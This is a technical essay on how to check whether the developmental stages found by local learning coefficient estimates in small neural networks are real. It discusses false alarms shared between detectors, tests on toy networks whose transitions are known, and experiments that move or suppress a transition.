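An attention score can also jump when the weights behind it change smoothly. A head assigns each earlier token a raw score, then exponentiates these scores and divides by their total to get shares of attention. Suppose there are 100 tokens, and one has a raw score s higher than the others, which are all equal. Its share of attention is eˢ/(eˢ + 99), which is 1% when s is 0, 7% when s is 2, 36% when s is 4, 80% when s is 6 and 97% when s is 8. If s grew at a constant rate, the head would appear to switch on partway through. A sharp rise in the prefix-matching score is therefore good evidence that the head's behaviour changed, but weaker evidence that its weights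 changed abruptly.

### Composition between heads

Composition scores need no input sequences at all. An induction head in the second layer relies on what a previous-token head in the first layer has written into the network's internal state. If the matrix W_OV describes what the first head writes, and W_QK describes how the second head decides where to attend, their K-composition score is

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖),

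where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is high when the second head looks for matches in the directions that the first head writes to. Because the formula divides by the size of both matrices, the score doesn't change if training merely makes a head's weights larger or smaller overall.

The language model's internal state has 256 dimensions, so the formula's null value, the score for two heads with randomly oriented weights, is about 1/√256, or 0.06. Heads that all use the same few dominant directions would score higher without having any special connection, so each pair's score also needs to be compared with those of other pairs.

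Hoogland and colleagues made such comparisons and found that, after composition began early in the second stage, the future induction heads kept composing with the two previous-token heads, while their scores with other first-layer heads fell in later stages. A network-wide disturbance would be unlikely to strengthen some pairs and weaken others in a way that fits the circuit's function. This selectivity is at least as valuable as evidence as the score's independence from the loss.

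The dates match the LLC boundaries less closely. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes K-composition in this network as rising gradually from around step 2,000, with an abrupt change in slope at about step 8,500. Most of the change in the prefix-matching and in-context learning scores comes after step 8,500. Weights, attention and losses therefore all support that boundary.

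The boundary at step 6,500 is the most interesting match between the detectors, but there is much less structural evidence for it. The previous-token score is the only structural metric reported to change there, and it had already begun to rise in the stage before. The induction circuit, measured by composition, develops continuously across step 6,500. The network may still have changed at that step in some way that these measurements don't show.

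Another measurement uses only the weights of the positional embedding, which has one vector for each position in the text. Hoogland and colleagues applied PCA to these vectors, and the plots came to resemble the curves of a random walk. But at step 6,400 the leading component explained 94.2% of the variance, compared with about 61% for a random walk. They infer that the positions lie roughly along a line, which would help a head find recent tokens. The comparison with a null model makes this good evidence of structure, but because the preceding snapshot was at step 3,200, it is poor evidence of when that structure formed.

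### Collapsing weights in the regression model

Layer normalisation rescales the network's internal state before it passes to the next part of the network. In the regression model, it multiplies each of the state's 64 entries by a learned weight. During the third and fourth stages, many of these weights in the final normalisation go to zero, and the model's prediction comes to depend on a handful of entries. Hoogland and colleagues did not use weight decay or any other explicit pressure towards small weights, so they attribute the collapse to a bias in the optimiser or the architecture.

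The collapse may explain the long fall in the LLC estimate. Once a normalisation weight is zero, the weights that multiply the corresponding entry no longer affect the output. Hoogland and colleagues reason that if the next linear map has D outputs, the true LLC should fall by D/2. A stricter count gives (D − 1)/2, because the normalisation weight must stay at zero. For a map with 64 outputs, the two figures are almost the same, 32 and 31.5.

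But in the final normalisation, only one output of the next map is the model's prediction, so D is 1 and there is no direct saving. The fall of 12.3 in the third stage would have to come from weights earlier in the network that now matter less, from some other change, or from the estimator. In the fourth stage the collapse spreads to earlier normalisations, which feed wider maps, and the estimate falls by 44.1, which is consistent with the larger saving there. Hoogland and colleagues say that establishing the link was beyond the scope of their paper, and that their argument strictly requires the weights to be exactly zero.

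The way the collapse was dated weakens it as evidence for particular boundaries. A table in the 2024 version assigns each step of the collapse to an LLC stage or substage, and places its end in the one that closes at step 320,000. This gives little support to that boundary, which has no form near it, because the intervals come from the LLC curve and a gradual process has to end in one of them. The start of the collapse is also uncertain. In the 2024 text, the final weights stay near their initial values until about step 80,000, but a caption dates the start of their collapse to before step 40,000. A date taken from the weights themselves, such as the step at which half of them first fall below 0.1, would allow a proper comparison with the LLC.

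The same model's token embeddings also lost dimensions towards the end of the second stage, and some of its attention heads came to attend to fixed positions regardless of content. Measuring the heads' attention doesn't require the loss, but it still depends on a sample of data, in this case regression inputs instead of random tokens.

### Newer measures of development

Some newer methods are designed to reveal internal structure but still take losses as input. In a 2024 study of attention heads, Wang and colleagues estimated a separate LLC for each head by letting the sampler change only that head's weights. A clustering algorithm then grouped the resulting curves in a way that matched the heads' types, such as previous-token heads and induction heads.

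The clustering takes the curves as its input, so it isn't independent of the estimates, although Wang and colleagues describe it as an independent check. The match with head types is better evidence, because they identified previous-token heads by their attention patterns. But that match shows which heads develop alike and doesn't confirm the date of any boundary. Every head's estimate also subtracts the loss of the same complete network. If the estimates use the same sample for this baseline, an error in it shifts all 16 curves together, so a bend at the same step in every curve would not count as 16 separate confirmations.

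Susceptibilities go further by measuring how each head responds to each kind of token. Researchers sample weights near a checkpoint and ask whether the changes to a head that raise the overall loss also raise the loss on a particular token by more than average. For a head C and a token y that follows a context x, the susceptibility is

−Cov[loss increase from changing C, loss on y after x − average loss].

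A negative susceptibility suggests that the head helps predict the token, and a positive one suggests that the head works against that prediction. *Embryology of a Language Model* shows that, up to a constant factor, a susceptibility approximates the rate at which the head's LLC estimate changes as that continuation becomes more common in the data. Susceptibility therefore belongs with the loss-based metrics. It uses the same sampler and baseline as the LLC estimate, and interpreting that rate also assumes that the checkpoint is at a minimum of the loss.

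Susceptibilities can still be usefully compared with one measurement from weights, K-composition. For tokens that continue a repeated pattern, susceptibilities stay small until around step 2,000, rise slowly, and then rise rapidly sometime before step 10,000. K-composition starts to rise at about the same step, and its slope changes within the same period. A baseline error could not have produced this agreement, because K-composition has no baseline. But the step where both start to rise is not an LLC boundary, so the agreement supports the circuit's gradual growth rather than the division into stages.

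Wang, Baker and colleagues also drew maps that place tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. On these maps, tokens that continue repeated patterns were mixed with other tokens at step 9,000 and formed a distinct band by step 17,500. But the researchers chose these checkpoints to fall at or near the ends of the LLC stages. A change spread evenly over the 8,500 steps would produce the same two maps as a sudden one, so the maps can't test the stage boundaries.

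The maps did reveal a structure that nobody had been looking for. Space characters that follow other spaces separated from the main body of tokens and later formed what the researchers call a spacing fin. One end of the fin had joined the main body by step 17,500, and the other end joined later, during the last stage. This may be a real late development, although the mapping method can distort distances. *Patterning* (2026) alters the training data to stunt the fin, as a check that susceptibilities respond to internal structure. So far, the results on internal structure come from what *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) calls "very small language models".

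The recent paper *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* examines small transformers whose performance on algorithmic tasks stays level for a long time and then improves suddenly. During the plateau, the internal states for different tokens become nearly parallel while the network slowly learns where to attend. The paper measures these changes from activations and attention instead of the loss, so it can detect development that a loss changepoint would date much too late. These measures still depend on the inputs chosen and on the same weights as the loss.

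### Metrics chosen after the boundaries

Using independent inputs doesn't help if researchers choose metrics because they agree. Hoogland and colleagues first locate the LLC boundaries, then "search for concomitant changes" in behaviour and structure. This is a sensible way to interpret a stage, but it makes agreement easier to find.

Suppose that each available metric has one conspicuous turning point, placed at random on a logarithmic axis between steps 100 and 50,000. The regions within 20% of the language model's four LLC boundaries cover about 24% of that axis. If researchers fix five metrics beforehand, at least four will match a boundary by chance only 1.3% of the time. If they try 20 metrics and report the ones that match, they will have at least four matches 74% of the time. Real metrics are correlated, so these figures are only illustrative. Outsiders can't do the calculation properly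 without knowing how many metrics the researchers tried.

A change supports a stage boundary only if it starts, stops or alters course there. Many of the reported changes happen during a stage instead. The n-gram score, for example, improves between steps 900 and 6,500. As with the forms and the substages, a change that falls inside a stage doesn't test whether the stage's boundaries are real.

Definitions can be adjusted in a similar way. An earlier study of susceptibilities, which *Embryology of a Language Model* summarises, found a component dominated by the two previous-token heads, the two induction heads and a head that attends to the current token. The standard description of an induction circuit doesn't include a current-token head, but the researchers then defined the circuit to include it and said that their method had found the circuit. The full match is therefore partly a product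 of the definition. The result is still impressive without the extra head. The component's two leading second-layer heads were the two induction heads, which would happen by chance only once in 28 tries, and the pattern held in all four networks the researchers trained.

Hoogland and colleagues reported finding no significant changes in the last stage of either model. This makes it unlikely that they accepted any small movement as a match, but it is weak evidence about the last stages themselves. On a logarithmic axis, the language model's last stage takes up only 17% of the run after step 100. Seven metrics with turning points placed at random would all miss it about a quarter of the time. Most of the metrics were also designed to detect bigrams, common sequences or induction, which the model had largely learned by the last stage.

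Nobody devised the induction metrics to fit these LLC curves, because composition scores date from 2021 and Olsson and colleagues published the prefix-matching and in-context learning scores in 2022. Hoogland and colleagues also adopted the two-layer architecture to compare their results with that earlier work. The LLC boundaries could therefore have fallen elsewhere, but the ones at 8,500 and 17,000 enclose most of the induction circuit's formation. This is better evidence than a match with a metric found by searching. Together, the metrics count as roughly one success, because induction heads are what improve the in-context learning score.

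The defence doesn't cover the choice of which heads to highlight. Researchers picked out the circuit's heads by their scores in the trained network. If a head was chosen for its high final score, that score must have risen at some point, although the choice doesn't determine when.

Fixing the choices in advance would remove most of the problem. Before computing an LLC curve for a new run, researchers would list the metrics, the rule for dating a change in each, and the largest gap that counts as a match. They would then report every metric that matched no boundary and every boundary that matched no metric. The one-layer language model shows why unmatched boundaries matter. Its bigram score, its use of the positional embedding and its n-gram scores all changed at step 900, so none matched the extra LLC boundary at step 400, which Hoogland and colleagues did not investigate closely.

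## Tests on models whose transitions are known in advance

The extra LLC boundary at step 400 of the one-layer language model may have been a false alarm, or it may have marked a real change that the chosen metrics missed. Nobody can tell which, because nobody knows what happened in the network at that step. Every count of agreement in a language model has the same problem, because when two detectors fire together, researchers can't tell whether both found a real change or both gave a false alarm.

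Studying only real transitions doesn't solve this. Suppose three detectors each fire in 80% of runs with a transition and 20% of runs without one. Their errors may be independent, or a shared source of error may make all three fire in 5% of runs. The table gives the expected numbers for 120 runs of each kind.

| Detectors that fire | Transition, independent errors | Transition, shared source | No transition, independent errors | No transition, shared source |
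|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 61.4 | 62.1 | 1.0 | 6.4 |
| Two | 46.1 | 44.9 | 11.5 | 7.2 |
| One | 11.5 | 12.0 | 46.1 | 38.3 |
| None | 1.0 | 1.1 | 61.4 | 68.1 |

A source shared by the detectors barely changes the results in runs with a transition, but it makes unanimous false alarms six times as common in runs without one. To measure this effect, researchers need systems in which they can establish whether a transition occurred without relying on the detectors.

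### A network whose solutions can be listed

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) studies a network that takes in six numbers, only one of which is non-zero at a time, compresses them to two, and tries to reconstruct all six. The weights for each input form an arrow in a plane, so a researcher can draw the whole network. At the solutions that matter most, the arrows in use point to the corners of a regular polygon. In the 5-gon, for example, five inputs have arrows and the sixth has none. In the 5⁺-gon, the network also always outputs the missing input's average value as its estimate of that input.

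Chen and colleagues listed 18 families of such critical points, where the gradient of the loss is zero, though they don't claim to have found them all. They also derived the exact LLC for three solutions.

| Solution | Loss | Exact LLC | Estimated LLC (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.0687 | 7 | 7.7 (0.85) |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.0618 | 8.5 | 9.9 (1.27) |
| 6-gon | 0.0482 | 8.5 | 9.0 (0.59) |

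The estimates are too high by roughly one standard deviation. The last two solutions have the same LLC but different losses, so even a perfect LLC curve would not show a real transition between them, although the loss would.

In the training experiments, Chen and colleagues started networks near a 4-gon, which has a high loss, to make transitions more likely. They then trained the networks on 1,000 examples for 4,500 passes. Whenever a network moved from one listed solution to another, the loss dropped and the LLC estimate jumped. The arrows confirm these transitions without using either detector, so this is good evidence that the two detectors respond together at real transitions.

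But the jump in the estimate may be due in large part to the drop in loss. For the table, Chen and colleagues tuned the sampler's step size to each group of solutions and discarded chains that moved to lower losses. They couldn't do this during training because they didn't know which solution a network would visit. Instead, they used one much larger step size. At some high-loss solutions, the sampler moved to a different solution with a lower loss, and the estimate became negative.

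A move from the 4⁺-gon to the 5-gon shows how large this effect could be. The loss falls by 0.0354, and the LLC rises from an estimate of about 5.8 to 7. With 1,000 examples, the standard setting for nβ is about 145. A sampler that started at the 4⁺-gon but spent its whole run around the 5-gon would return 7 − 145 × 0.0354, or about 1.9. The LLC curve would then jump by 5.1 at the transition instead of about 1.2. That entire jump would be the fall in loss multiplied by 145, so the detector would correctly identify the transition but provide no information beyond the loss curve.

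Chen and colleagues used 30 random seeds and published every run that had a transition, which was eight at most. They don't report the LLC estimates for the other runs, of which there were at least 22. Those runs had the same architecture and training settings but no transition, so they could be used to count false alarms. If the loss and the LLC estimate never both signalled a transition at the same time in 22 such runs, researchers could put the joint false-alarm rate below about 13% with 95% confidence.

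Training runs with transitions have to be identified from their weights, because theory alone is not enough. Theory predicts that a Bayesian learner will switch from the 5-gon to the 6-gon at about 600 examples, and when Chen and colleagues sampled from the Bayesian posterior, the switch appeared between 600 and 700. But they never saw that switch in ordinary training.

### Networks that learn one component at a time

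For deep linear networks, we know when the transitions happen as well as what the solutions are. When training starts from very small weights, the network moves between saddles, points where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) describes how each escape from a saddle raises the rank of the network's overall matrix by one, which means the network learns one more component of the relation between inputs and outputs.

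*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) gives the timing for two layers under gradient flow. A component of strength σ that starts at size ρ takes hold at a time of about

log(1/ρ) / (2σ).

While the component is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2σ, so this is how long it takes to reach a noticeable size. Shrinking ρ lengthens the wait but leaves the duration of the transition roughly unchanged, so a researcher can make the plateaus as long as they like.

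The example network has three inputs, three hidden units and three outputs, and it learns components of strength 4, 2 and 1. Each component starts at one millionth, and the learning rate is 0.001. The exact coefficients come from Aoyagi's formula, which Hitchcock and Hoogland restate. They apply to a network whose target is what has been learned so far, because a saddle is not a minimum of the full loss.

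| Components learned | Approximate step | Loss afterwards | Exact learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 10.5 | 3.5 |
| 1 | 1,700 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 3,500 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 6,900 | 0 | 4.5 |

At each transition, the loss drops and the outputs start to move at right angles to their previous direction. The learning coefficient rises at the first two transitions but not at the last.

The LLC estimate can jump at the last transition even when the coefficient itself doesn't change. A network with one component has two weights, u and v, and the loss ½(σ − uv)². Its coefficient is 1/2 both at the origin, where it has learned nothing, and after it has learned the component. But at the origin the loss curves downwards in one direction. With nβ = 20, γ = 100 and σ = 2.5, the estimate rises from −0.33 at the origin to 0.25 after learning because that downhill direction has disappeared.

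A researcher scoring detectors on this network would count that rise as a correct detection. This is fair if the claim is that the pace of learning changed, but it would not show that the detector responds to the learning coefficient. A test on known transitions should therefore record when each transition happens and the exact coefficient before and after it.

*A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks* (2026) notes that with more than two layers, the waiting time follows a power law in the starting size instead of a logarithm. The starting point also becomes so degenerate that the Hessian can fail to reveal the escape from it. A detector based on curvature could therefore work well on two-layer networks but badly on deeper ones.

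### Regression transformers with known destinations

The regression transformers that Carroll and colleagues trained are closer to language models. The solutions they approach are known in advance, but the timing of the transitions is not. Each network had 2.65 million weights. All but one trained on tasks drawn from a fixed set, which ranged in size from one task to 32,768, and the other had an unlimited supply. The reference points are two ideal predictors, ridge regression, which is optimal when the supply of tasks is unlimited, and dMMSE, which is optimal for a known finite set.

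Carroll and colleagues ran one PCA on the outputs of all the networks together, then projected the ideal predictors onto the same components. They left the predictors out of the PCA so that the method would not build in any movement of the networks toward them. Networks trained on up to 128 tasks ended near dMMSE, and those trained on 362 or more ended near ridge. Networks trained on 16 to 128 tasks first approached ridge, then turned toward dMMSE. Their loss on new tasks fell and then rose, with the minimum at about step 2,600 for 16 tasks and step 14,700 for 128.

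The LLC estimates agreed with this turn in only some of the networks. With task counts at the lower end of that range, the estimate spiked at about the step where the loss on new tasks was lowest. With more tasks, the spike was weaker or absent. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a late decline in the LLC, which affected every network, may have hidden it. The comparison therefore includes networks where the LLC estimate missed the turn as well as networks where it agreed, but Carroll and colleagues give no count of either.

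The ten networks with 362 or more tasks never left ridge, so they could serve as controls for this transition. If the transition were dated by the lowest loss on new tasks, without a further threshold, every control run would produce a false alarm, because every run has a lowest point. In the networks with 362, 512 and 724 tasks, that point came at steps 28,300, 34,400 and 39,900.

All the control networks started from the same weights, so the ten runs contain less information than ten independent runs would. The networks may also have gone through other real changes, so an LLC mark in one of them, though a false alarm about leaving ridge, may correctly indicate another change.

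### False alarms counted one detector at a time

Two recent studies count false alarms. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) tested a detector on five runs that grokked and twelve that did not. At the chosen threshold, the detector fired in four of the five and six of the twelve, so it was 1.6 times as likely to fire in a run that grokked (a likelihood ratio of 1.6). A looser threshold caught all five but also fired in eleven of the twelve. A stricter one caught two and fired in three of the twelve, again a ratio of 1.6. With only twelve controls, the 95% interval for the 50% false-alarm rate runs from about 21% to 79%.

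*What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* (2026) used training logs from runs with deliberate interventions and from unchanged runs. One statistic detected all 30 interventions and raised no alarms in ten unchanged runs. Ten runs are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to 26%.

Another experiment in that study is more relevant to the argument from agreement. The researchers briefly raised the learning rate, which made many channels (groups of neurons) go inactive in 21 runs but not in 19 others. Those 19 runs and 12 altered logs from unchanged training served as the 31 controls. A statistic computed from the training loss detected all 21 events but raised eight false alarms.

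These two studies don't report how often detectors raise false alarms together, and neither do those by Chen and colleagues and by Carroll and colleagues. The detectors' individual false alarm rates aren't enough to work this out, but researchers who have already run several detectors on the same logs could count the shared false alarms without training new models.

### The missing experiment

A direct test would plant a transition at a random time in some runs, leave it out of others, and count what the detectors do together. Two-layer linear networks make this easy, because the starting size of a component sets its date. For a component of strength 2 and a learning rate of 0.001, a transition at step 2,000 requires a starting size of about 0.0003, and one at step 5,000 requires about two billionths. The experiment would go as follows:

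1. Draw a date at random for each run and plant a transition there.
2. Pair the run with another that has the same seed, batches and learning-rate schedule but lacks the planted component. Add unpredictable noise to its targets so that the two losses start at the same level.
3. Give both runs the same disturbance near the chosen date, such as a drop in the learning rate, a change in the mix of data, or a slowdown like that of the two-speed quadratic. Leave some pairs undisturbed.
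4. Fix the smoothing, thresholds and tolerance in advance. Apply each detector without revealing which runs have a transition, when it happens or what the other detectors marked.
5. Confirm the real dates from the strength of the planted component in the weights, then tabulate joint hits and joint false alarms.

The disturbances are essential. Without them, hardly any detector would fire in a run with no transition, and the joint false-alarm rate would look low even if disturbances often trip all the detectors together. Reporting the results for each disturbance separately would show which ones trip them all.

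The step chosen for the transition also matters in the runs without one. Detectors that coincide somewhere in 5% of runs will coincide near any particular step much less often. Researchers should therefore use the same window around the chosen step in both runs of a pair.

If the true joint false-alarm rate is p, an estimate from N independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). For p = 0.05 and N = 120, this is

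√(0.05 × 0.95 / 120) = 0.020,

or 2 percentage points. Six joint false alarms in 120 runs would give a 95% interval of about 2% to 11%, which would put the 1/s ceiling anywhere from about 50 down to 9. This is imprecise but still useful. Three detectors with independent false-alarm rates of 20% would produce six or more unanimous false alarms only about once in 2,000 such experiments.

If researchers saw no joint false alarms in 120 runs, they could conclude only that the rate is probably below 2.5%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 runs. These figures assume that the runs are independent. If researchers used 24 sets of starting weights five times each, and results from the same weights had a correlation of 0.2, the 120 runs would provide about as much information as 67 independent runs.

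These tests would need only a modest amount of compute. Small linear networks train quickly, and even training 120 networks like those of Carroll and colleagues and estimating their LLCs would take only about 500 to 600 processor-hours.

### Whether the error rates would carry over to language models

The overall joint false-alarm rate measured in toy models would not carry over to a language model, because it depends on how often disturbances occur as well as how the detectors respond to them. Suppose a drop in the learning rate sets off all three detectors in 60% of toy runs. If such drops fall near 5% of the candidate steps in a language model, they would add 3 percentage points to its joint false-alarm rate. They would add nothing in the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, which trained at a constant learning rate. Researchers could measure how the detectors respond in toy experiments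 and use the language model's training records to count how often the disturbances occur.

A detector's response to known transitions may not carry over to other models either. *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation* reports that a detector, when transferred to new conditions, still responded to freezing part of a network but missed pruning and reductions in the learning rate. If error rates change this much between interventions on small networks, they could easily change between a linear network and a transformer.

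The errors in LLC estimates also depend on how degenerate the solution is. Plain SGLD is biased at the most degenerate solutions of a linear network, and Hitchcock and Hoogland found that the scaled sampler's estimates were too high at typical ones. Calibrating a sampler on one kind of solution therefore doesn't calibrate it for another, even in the same network. Hitchcock and Hoogland also warn that linear networks don't show every kind of degeneracy that learning systems can have. In realistic networks, there is usually no known value to calibrate against. Lau and colleagues make this point about ResNet18, an image classifier, and recommend comparing its LLC estimates only with one another.

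Toy transitions are also unusually easy to detect, because they separate long plateaus and the loss drops at each transition. In the language model of Hoogland and colleagues, the loss kept falling smoothly through the LLC boundaries. Hit rates from toy systems would probably be too high for boundaries like these. False-alarm rates could be too low, because a toy network on a plateau has almost no gradient, while the gradient of a language model in mid-training can distort the LLC estimate.

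A toy experiment would therefore be more informative if the detectors often raised false alarms together. Under such favourable conditions, that result would be a strong reason to distrust their agreement in a language model, unless researchers could show that the disturbance responsible was absent from its training. If joint false alarms were rare, the experiment would show only that the disturbances tested seldom cause them in networks much simpler than language models.

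## Experiments that move or suppress a transition

Researchers can also test a boundary in the kind of network they want to understand, by changing the training run and seeing whether the boundary moves. Suppose three detectors mark step 8,500 of a language model's training, and researchers claim that an induction circuit starts to form there. They then retrain the model in a way that delays the circuit by 3,000 steps. If the claim is right, the marks should move to about step 11,500. If unusual batches or a scheduled change in the learning rate produced the marks, they should stay at step 8,500, provided the new run keeps the same batches and schedule.

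Moving the transition helps with the problem of common causes because the researcher controls when the circuit forms. If a disturbance coincided with the circuit only by chance in the original run, there is no reason to expect it to move when the circuit does.

Boundaries unrelated to the circuit serve as controls. In Hoogland and colleagues' language model, the boundary at step 900 should not move if only the induction circuit is delayed. Later boundaries are worse controls because later stages may build on earlier ones. In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (2025), freezing a single layer partway through training delayed later stages, and in some runs the last stage never finished.

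### Making induction heads easier to form

Induction heads normally need two layers, because they rely on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. Olsson and colleagues removed this requirement. A head decides where to attend by comparing a query with a key for each earlier position. They replaced the key k at position j with a blend of two neighbouring keys,

σ(α)kⱼ + (1 − σ(α))kⱼ₋₁,

where α is a number that each head learns and σ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. With these "smeared" keys, a head in a single layer can look for a token that followed an earlier copy of the current one.

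If induction heads cause the abrupt improvement in using earlier text, one-layer models should now improve too, and deeper models might improve sooner. Both happened. Ordinary one-layer models never improve this way, and ordinary deeper models do so after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

Olsson and colleagues worried about a common cause, that models might learn at that point to combine layers in general, which would make possible both induction heads and other mechanisms that use earlier text. The improvement in a one-layer model can't have come from learning to combine layers, because the model has no second layer of heads to combine with the first.

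Smeared keys could also help with other tasks that depend on pairs of tokens, so the change isn't specific to induction. Olsson and colleagues conclude only that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for the improvement, and they rate this evidence as medium for small models and weak for large ones. For deeper models, they predicted only that the improvement might come earlier, not by how much.

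*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a small transformer with 19 numbers, three of which together make up an induction head. When training could change only those three, the head emerged at about the same time or slightly sooner, so the other 16 do not determine when that transition happens.

### Suppressing syntactic attention

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) both encouraged and suppressed an attention pattern while training BERT, a model that learns to fill in missing words. BERT's loss falls steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000. The pattern appears abruptly at the start of this fall, when some attention heads begin to attend to grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. The model's grammar improves sharply soon afterwards.

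To control this syntactic attention, they added a term to the training loss:

total loss = word-prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically related words).

A positive λ penalises such attention, and a negative λ rewards it. The grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences in which only one is acceptable. The score is the share of pairs in which the model assigns the acceptable sentence a higher probability. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

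| Syntactic attention | Word-prediction loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When suppression lasted throughout training, neither the jump in syntactic attention nor the later jump in grammar was clearly visible. This is good evidence that the jump in grammar depends on the jump in attention. The grammar score didn't simply follow the loss. The model with encouraged attention had the highest loss of the four but scored as well on grammar as the ordinary model.

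Comparing ordinary runs would have missed the connection, since Chen and colleagues found no correlation between syntactic attention and ability across seeds. Removing heads from a finished model wouldn't have shown whether the model needed them during learning. As Chen and colleagues point out, a network may fail without a component only because other parts have become entangled with it.

But the other boundaries moved. The suppressed model had an earlier break in its loss, at about step 6,000, which Chen and colleagues attribute to an alternative strategy that normally competes with syntactic attention. If structures compete, blocking one can bring forward the boundary of another, so a boundary that moves isn't necessarily the boundary of the structure the researcher changed.

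The effect also depended on how long the suppression lasted. Brief suppression made the jump in syntactic attention earlier and larger, longer suppression delayed and weakened it, and still longer suppression abolished it. Because duration can change even the direction of the effect, predictions need to specify the size and duration of the intervention as well as its target.

### One drop in the loss, three subcircuits

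A boundary can move with a structure without marking when that structure forms. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer transformers on a matching task. The network sees two labelled images and then a third from the same class as one of them, and has to give the matching label. The labels are random in each example, so memorising them doesn't help. The network first settles at 50% accuracy, guessing between the two labels shown. Then the loss drops suddenly, induction heads appear, and accuracy reaches 99.99%.

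To find out what the drop consists of, Singh and colleagues clamped parts of the computation. Throughout training, they replaced chosen activations with the values that a finished circuit would produce and left the network to learn the rest. Supplying perfect attention to the previous token changed the drop little. Supplying everything the first layer contributes to the circuit shortened the drop from about 200,000 iterations to 75,000. When they supplied the whole matching operation, so that the network only had to learn to copy the label, the loss fell smoothly, without a plateau or sudden drop.

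They conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the drop. One passes forward information from the previous token, one matches the query to the right place, and one copies the label to the output. Each develops fairly smoothly when the others are already in place.

Three smooth processes can produce a sudden drop in loss, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a network has three weights a, b and c, all starting at 0.1, with the loss ½(1 − abc)². Under gradient flow, a grows at the rate (1 − abc)bc, which is close to zero while b and c are small. The loss takes 8.7 units of time to halve when all three weights are trained, 1.9 when one is clamped at 1, and 0.35 when two are. With two clamped, the remaining weight approaches 1 exponentially, without a plateau.

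Singh and colleagues then changed the data and found that adding image classes slowed only the matching subcircuit, while adding labels slowed only the copying one. Either change delayed the drop in the full network. Varying only the number of labels would therefore show that copying can delay the transition, but it would not establish that the boundary marks the formation of the copying subcircuit. Matching can delay the transition too, and neither subcircuit has to form abruptly at the boundary.

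### Interventions that include LLC estimates

None of these experiments includes an LLC curve, and few studies both change a transition and track its LLC. Barez and colleagues write that the main goal of developmental interpretability is to explain rather than to predict or intervene.

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* tracks LLC estimates under changed conditions. An agent learns to find the shortest path between two places on a grid, and the researchers vary how much future rewards count and where the agent starts. They define a phase as a period of roughly constant regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward. The LLC estimate for the first phase was consistent across 25 seeds, at 28.4 ± 5.7. But both settings alter the regret itself, so varying them isn't an intervention on one structure inside the network.

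The one-layer language model of Hoogland and colleagues is a kind of architectural intervention, because a model with one ordinary layer can't form an induction circuit. As expected, the changes at step 900 still occurred at that step. But the one-layer model's LLC estimate also fell between steps 400 and 900, shortly before a bump in the loss, much as the two-layer model's did between steps 6,500 and 8,500. Such a fall therefore can't be a specific sign that an induction circuit is about to form.

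*Patterning* comes closest to the experiment needed. It uses the same two-layer architecture and changes how much certain tokens count in training, mainly those that continue a repeated pattern. The researchers trained sixteen models, four for each setting, giving the most strongly affected tokens a weight of 0, 1, 2 or 4. With a weight of 0, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed earlier and had higher final scores. The researchers measured these effects from attention patterns, so the measurements don't depend on the loss-based method used to choose the tokens.

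As a side effect of the intervention, the responses to word endings, numbers and opening brackets also changed somewhat in the models with a weight of 0. *Patterning* gives no LLC curves for these models, but it compares their losses on the original data. The losses mostly separated at about the time the circuit normally forms, but earlier with a weight of 4.

### Why detectors can move together without being independent

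The intervention changes the loss, so an LLC curve for those models would probably have changed too, whether or not it detected the circuit. The two-speed bowl is an extreme example, because its degeneracy never changes. Suppose a researcher halves the larger of its two curvatures, from 10 to 5, and keeps the starting outputs and sampler settings the same.

| Mark | Step with curvature 10 | Step with curvature 5 |
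|---|---|---|
| Flattest stretch of the loss between its two drops | 320 | 570 |
| Sharpest turn in the outputs | 500 | 870 |
| Plateau in the LLC estimate | 510 | 940 |

All three marks move later, by between 74% and 84%. The researcher would be right to conclude that the larger curvature helps determine when they occur. But the true LLC is 1 in both versions, and no structure forms in either. An intervention can confirm a cause of the detectors' marks without making the detectors independent, and their joint movement counts as one result rather than three.

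Interventions are most useful when they also include a structural measurement. In *Patterning*, researchers can separately measure when the circuit forms, whereas the bowl has no new attention pattern or composition between heads that could move along with the marks.

### Manipulations that separate the detectors

To find out whether a detector adds evidence beyond what the others provide, researchers need a manipulation that affects it differently. For example, they can change the data used to evaluate only that detector, without changing the trained networks.

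*Patterning* does this with small transformers that judge whether brackets are correctly nested. Two algorithms fit the training data perfectly. One checks the nesting, and the other checks only whether there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. The researchers made two new datasets, each designed to raise the LLC of one algorithm, and used them to re-estimate the LLC of 15 finished networks.

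The nesting algorithm's LLC estimates rose substantially, as predicted, while the counting algorithm's hardly changed. The other dataset was expected to raise the counting algorithm's estimates, but it lowered the estimates for all the networks, especially those that checked nesting. The researchers suggest that the changes to the data may have been too large for their approximation. Even so, the estimates changed while the weights stayed fixed, and both algorithms classify the added examples correctly, so the LLC estimates gave information that accuracy on those examples could not.

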